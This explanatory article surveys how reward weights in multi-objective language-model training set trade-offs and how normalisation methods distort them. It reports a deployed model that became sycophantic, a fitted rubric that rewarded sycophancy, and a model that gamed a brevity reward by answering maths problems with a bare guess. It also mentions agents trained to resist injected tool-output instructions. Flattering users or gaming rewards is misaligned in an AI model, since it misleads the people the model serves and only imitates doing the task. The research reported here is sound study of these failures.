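This can happen even if nobody changes the main weight. Suppose the primary signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.6. With only one of the new signals, the candid answer still scores 0.4 higher, but with both it scores 0.2 lower. OpenAI similarly reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

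The company never published the weights and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't be sure how much of the sycophancy came from the reward.

A thumbs-up labels a whole response as a success, but it doesn't show whether the user liked the answer because it was right or because it was agreeable. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. Such a trial is poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to win approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

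### A constitution turned into weights

If a reward has a separate term for sycophancy, a developer can check that term's weight before training anything. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built such a reward from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and found that one version rewarded sycophancy.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale and instructions for the grader. About 60% concern avoiding harm or being helpful. Each criterion should cover a single behaviour, and a higher score should always mean more of it. An early criterion for political balance didn't meet these requirements because it didn't distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither. They replaced it with separate criteria for liberal and conservative arguments.

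Sycophancy is hard to grade from a single response, since praise may be deserved. The grader therefore gets a second response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the model's judgement differs between the two.

Most of the 329 criteria hardly ever distinguished one response from another in the planned experiments. The researchers kept 89, namely those whose scores varied enough in at least one experiment and those they wanted to adjust. They then fitted weights for three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B:

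1. They collect several different responses to each prompt. For a poem that the user wants rated, there is one response for each rating from 1 to 5.
2. The model scores every response on the 89 criteria.
3. The same model reads the full constitution and picks the response that fits it best, then the best of those left, until it has ranked them all.
4. A program fits the weights to about 800 of these rankings.

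The fit uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. At each pick,

P(picking y) = exp(w·φ(y)) / Σ exp(w·φ(y′))

where φ(y) is the list of the response's scores and the sum runs over the responses still available. When only two are left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should be negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen, and positive for Gemma. Among responses with the same scores on the other 88 criteria, Gemma tended to rank the more sycophantic ones higher, even though it had been given the constitution.

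This weight doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for sycophancy. With 89 criteria and prompts from only four kinds of task, some criteria are probably correlated, and the sycophancy score may stand in for something else that Gemma favored. The same problem kept us from separating breakages from noise in the delivery robot's log. Whatever the weight reflects, training on a reward that includes it encourages sycophancy.

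### Correcting the weight

Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy and an equal one for "performative independence", shifting answers away from the user's opinion. Without the second penalty, a model might learn to contradict people. They then used the corrected reward to pick the best of the prepared responses to each training prompt, and trained the model to imitate those.

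To measure the effect, they asked each trained model to rate a text on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they didn't. A larger penalty narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Even the strongest penalties left some gap, partly because the grader sometimes gives the more sycophantic response the lower sycophancy score.

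A developer could also prevent such errors in advance by restricting the signs of the weights. The researchers fitted a second set of weights that had to be zero or positive for desirable behaviour and zero or negative for undesirable behaviour, leaving the two political criteria unrestricted, and got similar results. These constraints rule out a reward for sycophancy, but they don't require a penalty. If the rankings would otherwise give a weight the wrong sign, the fitted weight will usually be zero, and the developer still has to decide how heavily to penalise sycophancy.

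### Steering with the weights

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights would change the models' behaviour. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, all three models moved to the right, including on seven groups of topics left out of training. The opposite changes moved the models to the left. For Gemma and Qwen, the resulting range of political positions was at least as wide as that among existing models from various companies.

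For helpfulness, they used harmful requests where the more helpful answer is also the less safe one. They increased the weights on four helpfulness criteria and left the weights on all the harm criteria unchanged. The models became more helpful and more harmful. Raising one weight lowers the relative weight of every other criterion in the rubric, so avoiding harm became a lower priority even though the harm weights stayed the same.

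They set the largest weights to infinity, which gives their terms strict priority over the rest. This is easy to apply here because the program picks from a short list of responses instead of scoring every possible one.

The two adjustments were mostly independent. Harmfulness stayed fairly stable when the political weights changed, but raising helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially a Gemma model with a strong conservative weighting. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following changed little between settings, although some trained models did worse than the originals.

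In another experiment, the researchers deliberately corrupted the rankings for a task in which the model recommended one of two jobs to a person. They flipped more and more preferences to favour the job that stereotypically matched the person's gender. Models trained with ordinary neural rewards picked up the bias, but those trained with the rubric mostly didn't. The rubric can record that a model treats men and women differently, but it has no criterion for which of them gets which job, so the fitted weights can capture little of the bias. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because three quarters of the rankings used to fit the rubric's weights came from other tasks and were uncorrupted, while the researchers adapted the neural rewards using only corrupted pairs.

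Gaebler and colleagues list several limits. They steered only a few of the 89 criteria. Grading errors can distort both the weights and the choice of training responses. The method can't directly control behaviour missing from the rubric, and training may produce such behaviour in place of what was intended. Their models also imitated responses from a fixed pool and never searched for high rewards, so the experiments don't show whether the weights would still work under reinforcement learning. The spinning robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments is a reason to worry that they wouldn't, since the harm there came from behaviour far outside the data.

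They add that an explicit reward doesn't determine which priorities are right. No people ranked the responses, so the fitted weights describe how three language models applied the constitution, which may differ from how Anthropic would apply it.

### Weights as importance

Many rubrics give every criterion the same weight. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), this lets a response that names the wrong capital of France outscore the correct one by including a heading and a friendly closing.

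They take a weight to mean importance. Asking a language model for all the numbers at once gives unreliable answers, so their method asks which of two criteria matters more for the prompt, for every pair and in both orders. If the model gives the same answer both times, the more important criterion counts as α times the other. Otherwise the two count as equal. The program puts these ratios in a matrix **A** and takes as weights the vector *w* that solves

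**A***w* = λ*w*

for the largest possible λ. If the ratios are consistent with each other, these weights reproduce them exactly. If they aren't, the weights are a compromise, and the program can ask the model to reconsider. The mathematics comes from Thomas Saaty's work on decision-making in the 1970s.

Suppose the model judges correctness more important than reasoning, reasoning more important than tone, and correctness more important than tone.

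| α | Correctness | Reasoning | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

A wrong answer with good reasoning and a good tone narrowly beats a correct answer with neither when α = 2, but loses to it when α = 3. The model's judgements are the same in both rows, so the order of importance comes from the model, but how much each criterion counts relative to the others comes largely from α.

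Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each of six benchmarks, in which every prompt comes with two responses and a label for the preferred one. Their method picked the preferred response 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Other values of α from 2 upwards gave similar average accuracy, which suggests that few pairs in these benchmarks depend on the exact ratio. Training with these weights raised one small model's length-adjusted win rate on a standard test from 16.7% to 23.5%, while training with equal weights raised it to 19.1%.

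Decision analysts would object to asking how important a criterion is without giving the range over which it can vary. The objection is weaker here because a yes/no criterion can only change from failing to passing, but it applies fully to criteria with longer scales.

### Weights as evidence of quality

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow from the theory of school tests, where some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. Each criterion has a difficulty *d* and a discrimination *a*, and a response of quality *z* passes with probability

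P(pass) = F(a·(z − d))

where F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A high *a* means that good responses nearly always pass and poor ones nearly always fail. A network predicts *a* and *d* from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the reward is the *z* that best explains the response's passes and failures, with a mild pull towards the average. If F is a logistic curve, the order of the responses depends only on the sum of *a* over the criteria they pass, so discrimination acts as the weight. Yazdani and colleagues use a slightly different curve, under which difficulty matters as well.

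The main test model satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with this method than when trained on ordinary rubric points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1. Each figure comes from a single training run. The method also identifies which criteria are most informative about the current responses. Using it to grade only half of the criteria gave about the same result as grading all of them with ordinary points.

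A criterion's discrimination can differ from its importance, and this matters most for side objectives. If leaking personal data is unrelated to the rest of an answer's quality, a criterion against leaks provides little information about *z*, and a method that learns discrimination from the verdicts will tend to give it a low *a*, however much the designer cares about leaks.

The method also assumes that one shared quality makes every criterion more likely to be met. In the delivery robot example, runs A and D pass only "delivers at least eight parcels", while B and C pass only "breaks nothing", so no single quality makes both more likely. Yazdani and colleagues restrict their claims to rubrics with one shared target, and suggest using several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

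*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) treats a weight as a utility, positive for something desirable and negative for a violation. The method first adjusts the scores for dependencies between criteria. Without this adjustment, an answer that recommends the wrong drug might still earn points for explaining the dose.

*MetaRubric* (2026) sets base weights using four levels of severity, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and multiplies each weight by a factor that grows when the model keeps failing similar criteria. This focuses training on criteria the model often fails, but the resulting weights reflect both the designer's priorities and the model's failures. The base weights show the trade-off the designer intended.

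In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes a new rubric, including weights, for each emotional conversation. Training checks whether the order of the weights matches the kinds of support in the reply that people preferred, but it doesn't check the sizes of the weights. This again leaves open how much each kind of support should count relative to the others.

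### Reading priorities out of preference data

Developers also have large collections of existing comparisons, and would like to know what priorities a model trained on them will learn. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is hard because we can't tell from the winner alone which criteria it met. We can work in the other direction, finding the winner from the weights and the criteria each response meets.

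*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of plain-language principles that would let a language model reproduce people's choices. A model generates principles that could explain individual comparisons, and a program groups similar ones, keeps one from each group, tests them and discards those that don't help. The list is scored by the percentage of choices that a model following it gets right. It is readable but doesn't give the principles relative weights, so when two conflict, the outcome depends on the model applying them. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) also summarises comparisons as a small set of preferences, and finds that one set works across many topics.

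In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) come closer to fitting weights. They first ask which preferences a dataset could reveal. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, we can't learn from any number of votes whether people like formality, just as we couldn't learn anything about breakages by comparing runs B and C.

Their method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes the difference between the two lists in a pair. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few active features out of many, then finds 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model names each feature after looking at examples. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes the chance of winning:

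P(first response wins) = logistic(α + β·feature + γ·difference in length)

These features capture about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model can predict about people's choices. Across seven datasets, they revealed conflicting priorities. On Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, going along with violent or illegal requests lowers it by 14 points. A developer who trains on both datasets partly sets the weight on refusals through the number of comparisons from each, probably without meaning to. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the Arena comparisons in which users had voted against refusals, a reward model trained on the data improved by 37% on a safety test and did no worse overall.

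The coefficients still don't measure how much of one feature people would trade for another. Movva and colleagues fit each feature in a separate regression that controls only for length, so the coefficients of two features that usually occur together can both reflect the same votes. They also note that a feature may predict people's choices without causing them. A model trained on the data can still learn such a feature.

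### What people say they want from a chatbot

Asking people directly what they value can give different answers from watching them choose. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted themes in annotators' reasons for choosing responses and in answers to a survey about how AI should behave in general. Tone came up in 3.6% of the reasons and 25.5% of the survey answers, and fairness in 0.7% and 11.5%. The two groups were answering different questions, but a developer who took weights from the reasons would get very different priorities from one who took them from the survey.

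*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the qualities people said were important with how the same people scored responses. It used a public dataset in which 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100, then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The average importance rating was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 81 for safety. Features not in the survey, such as length, formatting and refusal language, predicted the scores at least as well as text measures of the seven qualities did.

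People who said a quality mattered to them gave higher scores to responses from models that other participants considered strong on that quality, but not to responses that scored higher on the researchers' text measure of it. The participants may have known what they wanted, and the text measures may have failed to capture it. A rubric can fail in the same way if its grader measures something other than what people mean by "factual" or "safe".

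Participants' concrete requests predicted how much weight they gave length in their scores, but their priorities among the seven qualities didn't. Those who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Chen and colleagues also found stable differences between people, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate personal weights well. Adding personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11 points.

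## How training changes the weights it is given, from 2024

Even well-chosen weights can produce the wrong trade-off, because training algorithms rarely use the weighted sum unchanged. They rescale the rewards first, and some also change the weights during training. Gaebler and colleagues' steering experiments avoided most of these changes because their models imitated responses selected with the rubric, but developers who use reinforcement learning can't avoid them.

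### Comparing responses within a group

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and co-authors introduced in 2024. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. A program scores each response on every reward and adds up the scores, using the weights.
3. It subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the response's advantage.
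4. It adjusts the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

As a formula, with *r* for the weighted total of one response,

advantage = (r − mean(r)) / std(r), where r = Σ wₖ·rₖ

Suppose the delivery robot's runs A, B, C and D form one group. The program divides all four returns by the same number, so within this group one breakage still offsets the reward for 1.8 parcels.

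The weights can lose their effect between groups. Suppose two runs in one group differ only by a parcel, and two runs in another group differ only by a breakage. The returns differ by 1 in the first group and 1.8 in the second, but after the division both groups have advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. Training therefore pushes equally hard for the parcel and against the breakage, whatever the value of *b*.

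Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, noticed a related problem. With two yes/no rewards and two responses, one of which earns neither reward, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other response earns one reward or both.

### Normalising each reward separately

Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group and only then adds them up:

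advantageₖ = (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

total advantage = Σ wₖ·advantageₖ

A response that earns both rewards now gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward. A final step then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts.

Liu and colleagues trained small language models to call software tools, solve maths problems and write code. On tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format more often with GDPO. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, another small model solved 29.8% before training, but 92% of its answers exceeded the length limit. After training, it solved 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its answers were too long with GDPO. These comparisons weighted the rewards equally, so they show that GDPO trains better models, but not that it preserves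 a trade-off somebody chose.

For the delivery robot, dividing each weight by the standard deviation of what it counts raises the exchange rate from 1.8 to about 3.2 parcels per breakage. Over the four runs, the standard deviation is 1.71 for parcels and 0.96 for breakages. A weight of 1 per parcel therefore becomes 0.59, a weight of 1.8 per breakage becomes 1.88, and the new rate is 1.88/0.59.

| Run | Intended return | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
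|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 0 | −1.19 |
| B | 7.0 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| C | 6.0 | −0.93 | 0.44 |
| D | 6.2 | −0.46 | −0.37 |

Run B still comes first, but A falls from second place to last, and C, the designer's least favourite, rises to second. If a blocked corridor leaves only A, C and D, the spreads change and the exchange rate becomes 3.6. Training then favours C, although the designer wants A.

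A GDPO weight is therefore closer to a decision analyst's swing weight than to a penalty per breakage. It sets the value of one standard deviation of a feature, and the size of that standard deviation changes with every prompt. *MO-GRPO* (2025), a forerunner of GDPO, presents a similar normalisation as a way to make all rewards contribute evenly without tuning their scales by hand. This helps when the scales are arbitrary, but it removes the designer's intended trade-off if she used the scales to express it.

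### Rewards that move together

Correlation between rewards can change the weights as well. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (WAS-PO), start from the observation that when two normalised rewards rise and fall together, the variation they share enters the sum twice. They express this by breaking the rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. If **C** is the matrix of correlations between the rewards and **w** the list of weights, then adding up the normalised rewards gives the components the weights

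effective weights = **C**^½ **w**

The accuracy reward was given a weight of 1 and the format reward a weight of 0.5. The average correlation was about 0.65, so the effective weights were 1.11 and 0.81. Format therefore counted 73% as much as accuracy instead of 50%.

This shift is equivalent to turning the weight vector by 9.6 degrees. Adding a third reward, for length, gave an angle of 16.0 degrees, and adding a fourth, for structure, gave 20.7 degrees. Much of the correlation came from the design of the rewards, because the program set all the other rewards to zero whenever accuracy was zero. The angles describe rewards normalised over the whole batch. GDPO normalises within each prompt, and the researchers didn't record the correlations there.

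Whether the shift is an error depends on what the designer meant the weights to apply to. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three possibilities.

| The weight should apply to | What training should do |
|---|---|
| The raw reward | Add up the raw rewards, with no correction for correlation |
| The uncorrelated component closest to that reward | Remove the correlations, then add |
| How closely the total varies with that reward | Use the weights **C**⁻¹**w** |

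They choose uncorrelated components, arguing that a weight of 0.3 on length should not grow just because length is correlated with accuracy. Raw rewards are the better choice when the weights are meant as an exchange rate. A designer who will give up 1.8 parcels to avoid a breakage would make the same trade even if busy shifts tend to have more parcels and more breakages. If two rewards count the same harm, as breakages and loud noises did in the robot's log, she can correct the list of features herself.

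### When the correction reverses a reward

WAS-PO removes the correlations by multiplying the normalised rewards by **C**^−½, a step called whitening, before it adds them. (*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) had already combined whitening with another kind of normalisation.) Whitening can make a weight negative. With two rewards weighted w₁ > w₂ > 0 and correlation ρ, training pushes the lighter-weighted reward down whenever

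ρ > 2w₁w₂ / (w₁² + w₂²)

For initial weights of 1 and 0.3, the weight on the second normalised reward becomes negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01.

Olaleye and colleagues saw this on school maths problems, where a correct answer earned 1 and a correct answer in the requested format earned another 0.3. At first the model formatted nearly all its correct answers, so the two rewards were almost identical. Whitening then favoured answers that were correct but unformatted. The rewards were soon no longer closely correlated, but the program averaged its estimate of the correlation over many steps, so the reversal continued. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. With GDPO, both ended at 0.86. The researchers warn that the reward with the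 smaller weight could be a safety reward, and advise against whitening a safety reward unless its weight can't go below zero.

On tool calling with three or four rewards, WAS-PO earned about 4% more training reward than GDPO, in all ten pairs of runs. The gain didn't carry over to new prompts. With three rewards, held-out accuracy was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446, a difference that could be chance. With four, it was about 0.03 lower, but the researchers had scores for only two pairs. With two rewards, WAS-PO also earned less training reward than GDPO. WAS-PO also normalises over the batch instead of within each prompt, and the researchers tested the two changes separately only with two rewards. They don't recommend the method for improving accuracy.

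### Keeping the weights in the sum

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use the correlations differently. They leave GRPO's weighted total alone and change only what they divide it by:

advantage = (r − mean(r)) / √(sum of all entries of **C**)

Here **C** contains the correlations within one group. Every response in the group has the same denominator, so the exchange rate within the group stays at the value the designer set. The table compares the methods on the delivery robot, treating the four runs as the whole batch.

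| *b* as set | GRPO and CorrGRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

WAS-PO gives almost the same exchange rate whatever the designer sets, so it comes close to her 1.8 only by coincidence. Parcels and breakages are so strongly correlated in these runs that whitening almost cancels the designer's choice, and the result depends mainly on their spreads.

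CorrGRPO also does better between groups in the earlier example. When only one reward varies within a group, the denominator is 1, so the advantages are ±0.5 for the parcel and ±0.9 for the breakage, which keeps their ratio at 1.8. When several rewards vary, the denominator depends on their correlations, so the balance between groups can still shift.

Hu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model passed 51.5% of coding tests on average with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. They also trained agents to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a score combining both aims, the smallest agent reached 90% with CorrGRPO and 60% with GRPO, while the largest scored almost the same with either method. The security experiments only weighted the two aims equally, so they don't show how well CorrGRPO follows other weights.

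### Easy objectives

Changing a weight may do little when one objective is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained a model on maths with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length in steps. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

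If behaviour stays the same when a weight changes, that doesn't prove training ignored the weight. The delivery robot also behaves the same way at *b* = 1.8 and *b* = 50, because run B is best at both. But in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found cases where models ended up pursuing only the side objective. In one, they rewarded a model for correct answers and for brevity, and it learned to reply to a maths problem with only a guess. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed this but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

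The reward itself is part of the explanation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a brief answer earns *v*. A guess is always brief but never right, while a full solution is never brief and is right with probability *p*. The guess earns *v* and the solution earns *p* on average, so guessing earns more whenever *p* is below *v*. With equal weights, guessing earns more unless full solutions are always right. Li and colleagues prove that when guessing earns more, an idealised version of GRPO ends up guessing wherever it starts.

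GRPO probably distorts the weights further by dividing by the spread of rewards within each group of responses. When every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. The division rescales that difference to a standard size, so a brevity weight of 0.01 affects the update as much as a weight of 1.

Both groups of researchers fix this by giving the side reward only to responses that succeed at the main task. With this change, Liu and colleagues' length weight had a steadier effect, and GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. Li and colleagues first train briefly on each reward alone, then treat the reward that changes the model least as the main task. In one experiment, a model trained this way solved 58% of problems within four attempts, against 22% for one trained by simply adding the rewards, and its answers were still 44% shorter than those of a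 model trained only on correctness.

The same rule would be a mistake for a side objective like safety. If breakages counted only on runs that delivered enough parcels, a robot that delivered too few could break anything without penalty.

### Extra weight that lowered the score

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested whether reward weights affect a model's behaviour. They trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automatic measures scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax, readability and faithfulness to a reference diagram. The researchers compared equal weights with weightings that gave one quality 60% and the other two 20% each. Their algorithm, which is related to GRPO, also normalises the weighted total within a group.

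| Quality with extra weight | Llama, equal weights | Llama, extra weight | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Faithfulness | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

Each figure is the score for the quality named in its row. For Llama, giving a quality more weight lowered its score every time instead of raising it. Qwen's diagrams became more readable when readability had more weight, but their syntax score fell to 0.812. Giving faithfulness more weight also made Qwen's diagrams more readable, but slightly less faithful.

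Rombach and colleagues think readability improves most easily because a model can always draw a simpler diagram. They also suggest that when one score dominates the total and the responses in a group hardly differ on it, the advantages are mostly noise.

The weights may not have caused Llama's collapse, however. The researchers programmed the equal-weight reward in two ways that should give identical results, but Llama's syntax scores were 0.869 and 0.926. When they skipped the usual fine-tuning on example diagrams, the same two versions scored 0.839 and 0.664, so a collapse just as bad can happen with equal weights. With only one trained model per setting, we can't separate the effect of the weights from random variation between training runs.

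They recommend equal weights unless there is strong evidence for others. Equal weights may be safer for training, but they also set a trade-off. In this case, breaking one of the 16 syntax rules throughout a diagram lowers the reward about as much as dropping from best to worst on one of the 15 readability measures. Someone who needs valid diagrams more than readable ones would not choose that trade-off.

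### Weights that move during training

If fixed weights work badly, a program can adjust them as the model learns. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one method for designers who have chosen weights and another for those who haven't.

The method for chosen weights leaves them unchanged and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model achieves a combination of scores that no earlier version matched. Because the factor applies to every objective, the exchange rate between objectives stays the same. GRPO, as described above, divides by the spread, which would cancel the factor, so the method should affect only algorithms that skip that step.

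When there are no chosen weights, the program starts with equal ones and updates them as follows:

wₖ ← wₖ · exp(step size × influenceₖ), then rescale the weights to add up to 1

An objective has a large influence if learning it changes the model a lot and also helps the other objectives. On maths problems, the weight on conciseness soon fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy. With GRPO, the resulting models were as accurate as those trained with the best fixed weights, and their answers averaged 650 tokens instead of 831. Answers became shorter even though the weight on conciseness had fallen, so the final reward weights don't describe the final trade-off between objectives.

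Lu and colleagues report limited gains for two models that became less accurate whenever their answers got shorter. Accuracy and brevity conflict in those models, and optimizing for efficient learning provides no basis for choosing which to prioritize.

Other methods use different signals to adjust the weights. *SAW* (2026) adjusts each objective's contribution according to how much its scores still vary relative to their average, so that noise from nearly finished objectives doesn't drown out the rest. *APEX* (2026) makes a similar argument about image generation, where some objectives level off earlier than others. In *JudgePanel* (2026), the correction grows with the distance between a reward and its target, so the designer chooses targets instead of weights, much as she chose a limit on harm in Safe RLHF.

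With methods that follow learning progress, the designer still chooses the objectives, but the program sets the trade-offs between them. Suppose the delivery robot quickly learns to avoid breakages, and the program lowers *b* from 1.8 to 1 so that training can concentrate on parcels. If the robot then becomes fast enough for run A, it will switch to A and break two objects, because A scores higher than B whenever *b* is below 1.5. A designer using such a method could restore her own weights for the last part of training.

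Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, consider reward weights too unreliable for controlling trade-offs. They train one policy per reward, plus one that represents bad answers, and combine the policies' predictions when generating each word. Users can change the mixture without retraining. In theory, the mixing weights act as reward weights, but each policy learns from normalised scores, so the units are again unclear. Users have to find the right mixture by looking at the answers.

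### Checking the trade-off before and after training

A developer can catch some of these problems by logging more than the total reward. Olaleye and colleagues suggest recording every reward for a few dozen steps before the main run, estimating the correlations, and calculating the effective weights, but they haven't tested this procedure. For GDPO, the spread of each reward within its groups matters at least as much, because training trades rewards against each other according to each weight divided by that spread. The log should also show how often only a side objective differs within a group, since GRPO ignores the size of its weight in those groups.

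The next check is to change one weight at a time, as Liu and colleagues did, and retrain. More weight on safety should make the model safer, or at least no less safe. Each setting needs several runs because a single pair of runs can differ by more than the weights explain, as Rombach and colleagues' matching rewards show. Repeated retraining is expensive for a large model, and a small model may not behave the same way, as Li and colleagues found for brevity.

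Neither check shows which trade-offs the trained robot will make. The designer can test this by offering it choices in which breaking one object lets it deliver one extra parcel, then two, three and four. A robot with the intended exchange rate will break the object for two or more extra parcels, while one trained at 3.2 parcels per object will do so only when offered four.

A designer can compare versions of a language model trained with different settings. When Liu and colleagues gave GDPO's length reward only to correct answers, the model's accuracy on AIME problems rose by 4.6 percentage points, but the share of its answers over the length limit rose by 12.1 points. On an easier set of problems, the share of overlong answers rose by 1.3 points and accuracy didn't improve. The designer can say whether she would accept either result without knowing any of the weights.
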